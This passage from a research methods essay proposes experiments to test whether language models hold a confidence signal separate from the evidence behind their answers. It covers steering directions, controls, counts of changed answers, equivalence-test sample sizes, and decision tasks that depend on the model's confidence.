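| Mattes and Soutschek: current near the midline | Before | Mean confidence down | Yes, by about 2 points undetected |
| Saccenti and colleagues: current across the forehead | Before | Mean confidence up, sensitivity down | Yes, by up to 3 points undetected |
| Rahnev and colleagues: pulse to the visual cortex | Before | Mean confidence up | Yes, and it fell |
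| Di Luzio and colleagues: parietal-to-visual pathway | Before | Efficiency up | Yes, no clear change |
| Fleming and colleagues: late pulse to the premotor cortex | After | Confidence in correct answers down in one of two tasks | No |
| Kumaran and colleagues: steering stated confidence | After | Mean confidence up and down | No |
| *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*: steering answer margins | Before | Willingness to answer up and down | Yes, and it fell on answered questions |
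| Baroni and colleagues: ablating entropy neurons | During | Certainty about the next word up | Hardly |
| Phua: removing the self-model | Before | Sensitivity down to chance | No |

In some experiments, accuracy could not have changed because the answer was already fixed or the agent's actions bypassed the damaged part. Unchanged accuracy in those experiments is not evidence that confidence is separate from the processing that produces the answer. In most of the others, accuracy could have changed by a few percentage points without anyone noticing. Steering Gemma before it answered comes closest to a real test, but the published figures don't show whether its preferred answers stayed the same. A convincing experiment would steer a model before it chooses and then check whether any of its answers changed.

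### Finding a confidence direction

The simplest suitable task offers a fixed set of answers and no option to abstain, so the model has a preferred answer to every question. A visual task with two answers, such as judging which of two patches has higher contrast, would also let researchers set the strength of the evidence and measure d′ and meta-d′.

The questions should be moderately hard for the model. If it gets nearly every question right, its confidence can drop a lot without changing any of its top answers, and if it gets none right, its accuracy cannot fall. GPT-2 Small had both problems in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), where it got 99.5% of a copying task right and none of an arithmetic task.

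Confidence has to be measured separately from the probabilities of the options, for example by a rating the model gives after its answer, because the test requires those probabilities to stay the same.

To find the confidence direction, researchers would compare the model's activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Both sets should contain only correct answers and the same mix of options, as they did when Kumaran's group built its vectors. They should also be equally difficult, because a correct answer given with low confidence is often a lucky guess. Kumaran's group measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o got a question right in 20 attempts with the options in different orders. The same measure would work here, but the model under study should make the attempts. For example, researchers could pair two questions that the model gets right in 16 of 20 attempts, where it rates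 its confidence at 90% on one and 60% on the other.

Pairs of equally difficult questions with different confidence ratings may be rare. If confidence depended only on the evidence, as a single-stream account holds, equally difficult questions would get much the same rating, and the remaining differences might be mostly noise. Failing to find a usable direction would then be weak evidence for that account.

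The researchers would next remove whatever the confidence vector v shares with a vector e that represents the evidence for the answer:

v′ = v − (v · ê) ê

Here ê is e scaled to a length of 1. If the cosine similarity of v and e is s, the remaining vector v′ has √(1 − s²) times the length of v. Kumaran did this subtraction in Gemma 4 with vectors for stated confidence and answer probability, and between 88% and 94% of the length remained. In Gemma 3, where the two vectors were much more alike, only 60% would have remained. Even a perpendicular vector can affect the answer, because later layers may combine the two signals.

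The direction should also work on questions unlike those used to find it. Miao and Ungar built a vector from mathematics problems alone and tried it on a test covering many subjects. It could lower Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence rating from 19% to 4% or raise it to 76%.

### Steering before the choice

Researchers would steer the model from the end of the question until it chose an answer, then stop steering and ask for the rating. Any change in the rating would have to come from the answer or from activity that the steering left behind. This may not change the rating in some models, since steering at the token just before the answer did not change Gemma's stated confidence. Another run with the steering left on during the rating would show whether the direction can change the rating at all.

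Researchers should steer the model in both directions and at several strengths. Abnormal activity from any source might well lower a model's confidence, but it is unlikely to raise confidence when the steering vector points one way and lower it when the vector is reversed. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) used 11 strengths, from 0.1% to 200% of the typical size of a layer's activations, a scale that allows comparison between layers and models. The most persuasive result would be a steady change in confidence at low strengths, well below those that change any answers.

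Ablation alone would be a weaker test, because a direction may represent the evidence even if removing it leaves accuracy unchanged. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes a network trained to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. Removing the single direction that tracked motion evidence changed accuracy by less than 0.5%, presumably because the network could still get that information elsewhere.

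### Comparison directions

Steering a model along a random direction shows how much any push of the same size disturbs it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used this control for a direction that predicts whether an answer is correct. On 617 questions that often lead models to repeat common falsehoods, switching from downward to upward steering raised the share of correct answers by 9.1 percentage points. A random direction changed the share by −0.8 points and a perpendicular one by −0.3, and neither change was significant. The scoring counted words shared with known right and wrong answers, so part of the gain could have come from changes in wording.

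A random direction is a weak control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it will usually overlap very little with the directions the model uses. A stricter control would use the same trials as the confidence vector but shuffle the "high" and "low" labels before calculating the difference. The resulting vectors would still follow the model's usual patterns of activity. If the real vector changed confidence more than any of 99 shuffled vectors, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1%.

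The researchers would also steer along the evidence direction, to look for a double dissociation. A complete one, with confidence steering changing only ratings and evidence steering changing only answers, is probably too much to require, because even a separate confidence process should respond to stronger evidence. A fairer standard uses the model's normal relationship between accuracy and confidence. Suppose easier questions raise accuracy by 10 points and the average rating by 8. Evidence steering that raises accuracy by 10 points should then raise the rating by about 8, while confidence steering should raise the rating without raising accuracy.

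*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) provides good data for finding a direction that represents evidence in models that process video. It contains 1,404 pairs of simulated physical scenes. One video in each pair shows enough to answer a question about the outcome, and the other hides the necessary evidence, for example behind a wall. Steering a single layer along the direction that separates the two kinds of video made models abstain more or less often. This meets part of the standard, because the intervention came before the answer and could shift behaviour either way. But the two kinds of video differ in the evidence they contain, so the direction probably represents missing evidence rather than the model's estimate of its own correctness. An abstention rate also doesn't show which answer the model would have given if it hadn't abstained.

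Results from Pramono and colleagues suggest also comparing the intervention with a plain instruction. When they told Gemini 3.1 Pro to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, it abstained on 83% of the unanswerable videos instead of 30%. Accuracy on the answerable ones stayed at 72%, and unnecessary abstentions rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%. A simple shift in criterion that produced the same rise in unnecessary abstentions would have raised abstentions on the unanswerable videos to only about 47%. A sentence in a prompt can therefore make a model's abstentions more discriminating without changing its accuracy, so a steering result is more interesting if it does something an instruction cannot.

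### Equal accuracy with different answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with and without steering.

| | Right with steering | Wrong with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Right without steering | 640 | 60 |
| Wrong without steering | 60 | 240 |

Accuracy is 70% both times, but the steering changed the outcome on 120 questions, or 12%. It may also have changed some of the answers to the 240 questions in the last cell from one wrong answer to another. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would miss these changes and report a perfect dissociation.

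When engineers compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, many of its answers often change while its accuracy stays about the same. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that compression usually changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Answers changed most often when the model had only a slight preference for its top option over the next one. This preference tended to be weaker for wrong answers, so they changed more often than right ones. That helps explain how a mostly accurate model can gain about as many right answers as it loses.

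*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two compressed versions of a model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their accuracy differed by only 0.58 points, but one version alone correctly answered 9.1% of the problems, and the other alone correctly answered 8.5%. Singh also collected 1,707 published comparisons between models and their compressed versions. Accuracy was identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

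Compression, which doesn't target any particular ability, can change many of a model's answers while leaving its accuracy intact. A steering vector that only disturbed the activations could do the same. The test should therefore count every changed answer, including changes from one wrong answer to another, and report separately on questions where the top two options were close. The confidence direction should change no more answers than the shuffled directions do.

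The evidence could change even if the answers stay identical, so the relative probabilities of the options should stay the same too. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far a small decision model can shrink before its decisions change, measures changes in these probabilities as half the sum of the absolute differences. If four options go from 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% to 55%, 27%, 13% and 5%, the measure is (5 + 3 + 2 + 0)/2 = 5 percentage points. The top answer is the same, but its lead over the runner-up has grown from 20 points to 28.

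### An equivalence test

With an ordinary significance test, a small enough experiment will nearly always fail to find a change in accuracy, even if there is one. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that any change is small. The researchers state in advance the largest difference they would regard as negligible, such as two percentage points, and claim equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference falls within that margin.

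In the example above, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.12/1,000), or 1.1 points, so the interval extends 1.8 points either side of zero and the experiment just passes. It could have failed if two of the answers had changed differently. When 12% of outcomes change, an experiment of this size would pass only about one time in seven, even if steering had no effect on the model's true accuracy.

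For an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero, the number of questions needed is

n = (1.64 + 1.28)² × d / m²

where d is the share of outcomes that change between right and wrong, and m is the margin. Singh's published figures use 0.84 in place of 1.28, which gives 1,855 questions for 12% and a two-point margin. That number is too low. The difference has to be shown to be above −2 points and also below +2. With 1,855 questions, each half of the test has an 80% chance of passing, but both pass only 60% of the time.

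| Outcomes that change | Questions for a margin of 2 points | Questions for a margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2,570 | 10,280 |
| 3% | 640 | 2,570 |
| 1% | 210 | 860 |

The margin should depend on how much of the change in confidence a hidden change in accuracy could explain. If ratings normally rise by 0.8 points for each point of accuracy, a hidden one-point gain in accuracy would explain 8% of the effect when steering raises the average rating by 10 points, but 80% when steering raises it by one point.

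An equivalence test on overall accuracy cannot replace comparing individual answers. If an intervention turned 6% of a model's answers from right to wrong and another 6% from wrong to right, accuracy would stay the same, and with enough questions the model would pass the test at any margin.

### Repeats and pairs

A language model can answer the same question with and without steering, and the unsteered attempt leaves no memory that could affect the steered one. People improve with practice, get tired and may guess what the experimenter expects. Cortese and colleagues could analyse only about 122 trials per person in each test, and the trials before and after training were separate attempts, between which the person had changed.

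Measuring a change in accuracy is much more precise when the model answers the same questions both times. If a model gets 70% right, the difference in accuracy between two separate sets of 1,000 questions has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. If it answers the same 1,000 questions twice and 1% of its answers switch between right and wrong, the standard error is 0.3 points.

Rerunning a model gives identical results only if the computation is identical. Small rounding differences can arise when the computer processes a different number of questions at once, and they may change a decision when two options are nearly tied. *Sirius-Tiamat* reruns the unaltered model with different batch sizes and question orders to see how many decisions change without an intervention. A steering experiment could use the same check or keep the batches identical throughout.

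Researchers also have to be sure where their code intervenes. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compares two ways of ablating attention heads in the same model. The two methods used the same numbering for the heads but intervened at different points in the computation, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

A claim about language models in general would also need results from several models, because even thousands of questions put to one model test only that model. *The Confidence Manifold* repeated its steering in six models, and in all of them the learned direction had an effect at least four percentage points larger than that of the controls.

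### Uses of confidence beyond the rating

An intervention that changes a model's confidence ratings might change only how the model reports its confidence. Researchers could test this by giving the model decisions that depend on how likely its answer is to be right.

Suppose a right answer earns one point, and the model can give up 0.3 points for a hint that reveals the answer. With the hint, it always earns 0.7 points. Without it, the model earns p points on average, where p is its chance of being right, so it should take the hint only when p is below 0.7. If steering raises the model's confidence from 60% to 80%, it should stop taking the hint. If it reports 80% confidence and still takes the hint, the steering has probably changed only the report.

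Another decision could be whether to follow an adviser who disagrees. In a task with two possible answers, the adviser might be right 75% of the time and make errors independently of the model. The model should then follow the advice only when its own answer is less than 75% likely to be right. For a vision model, the adviser could be a second source of evidence, as in the experiment with conflicting sights and sounds that Cortese and colleagues proposed for people.

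Testing both when the model buys hints and how it weighs advice is more informative than testing either alone. If steering changed the model's estimate of its own correctness, the model should treat a question it now rates at 80% much as it treats questions it normally rates at 80% in both decisions. A shift in the criterion for one decision would not have that effect on the other.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes a task that could make this prediction more precise. The researchers told models to answer only if they were more than T% confident, and varied T from 0 to 100. A one-point increase in confidence, measured from answer probabilities, offset a 0.66-point increase in the instructed threshold in Gemma 3 27B and a 1.80-point increase in GPT-4o. If researchers measured this ratio for stated confidence, they could calculate how far steering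 should move the threshold at which the model abstains half the time.

The model's confidence rating should not appear in the text before decisions such as whether to take a hint. If a steered model wrote down a higher rating and then declined a hint, it might only be responding to the written rating. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) replaced the certainty ratings in half-finished solutions with 95%, 50% or 10% and had four models continue them. The inserted ratings influenced how the models continued, although the models' own ratings had rarely indicated errors.

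### Reading the result

| Result of steering the confidence direction before the choice | Account it favours |
|---|---|
| Ratings change, but answers, option probabilities and later decisions do not | A change in reporting |
| Ratings and later decisions change, but answers and option probabilities do not | A confidence estimate separate from the option scores |
| The order of the options stays the same, but their probabilities become more or less even | Rescaled evidence, as with entropy neurons |
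| More answers change than with shuffled directions, even if accuracy is equal | Evidence shared by the choice and the confidence |
| As many answers change as with shuffled directions, and ratings move no more | A general disturbance |
| Nothing changes | None, unless the method works on a model with a known confidence module |

The second result would be the most interesting, but it would not prove that the model has separate evidence for its confidence. The same evidence could feed two readouts, one for the choice and one for the confidence rating, and steering might affect only the rating readout.

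A single evidence signal can produce a double dissociation. Suppose the model answers "left" when x is negative and "right" when it is positive, and its confidence depends only on how far x is from zero. Multiplying every x by 1.5 raises confidence without changing any answers. Reversing the sign of x on some trials changes the answers on those trials but not the confidence in them, so accuracy falls if the model is usually right.

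*Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) reports a similar pattern in LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole passage over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Swapping letters in mathematics problems lowered its accuracy from 56% to 37%, while its average certainty fell only from 0.988 to 0.982. Adjusting the certainty scores afterwards lowered them greatly but could not change the answers. The answers and the certainty scores came from the same token probabilities, so the pattern can arise without a separate confidence process. The scores were so close to their maximum that they hardly responded to the loss of evidence.

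Measuring metacognitive sensitivity would help here. In the example with x, reversing signs produces errors that get as much confidence as correct answers, so the ratings become less useful for telling the two apart. The letter swaps also reduced the area under the ROC curve, from 0.67 to 0.58. A double dissociation between accuracy and mean confidence is therefore weaker evidence than one between accuracy and sensitivity.

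A stricter test would compare questions for which the model gives the options nearly identical probabilities. If its confidence ratings still separated right answers from wrong ones, they would have to depend on information that the option probabilities lack. If ablating the confidence direction then removed this separation but left the answers and option probabilities unchanged, that would be good evidence for a second-order process.

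Current models may not pass, because in the four models that Kumaran tested without written reasoning, the part of stated confidence that answer probability could not predict was no better than chance at identifying correct answers. A model can also lose information between its stored knowledge and its option scores, so even if it passed, its ratings might draw on the lost information. Researchers could test this by steering the earlier activity that represents the stored knowledge. If this changed both the answers and the extra information in the ratings, the two would share a source, even if later interventions could separate them.
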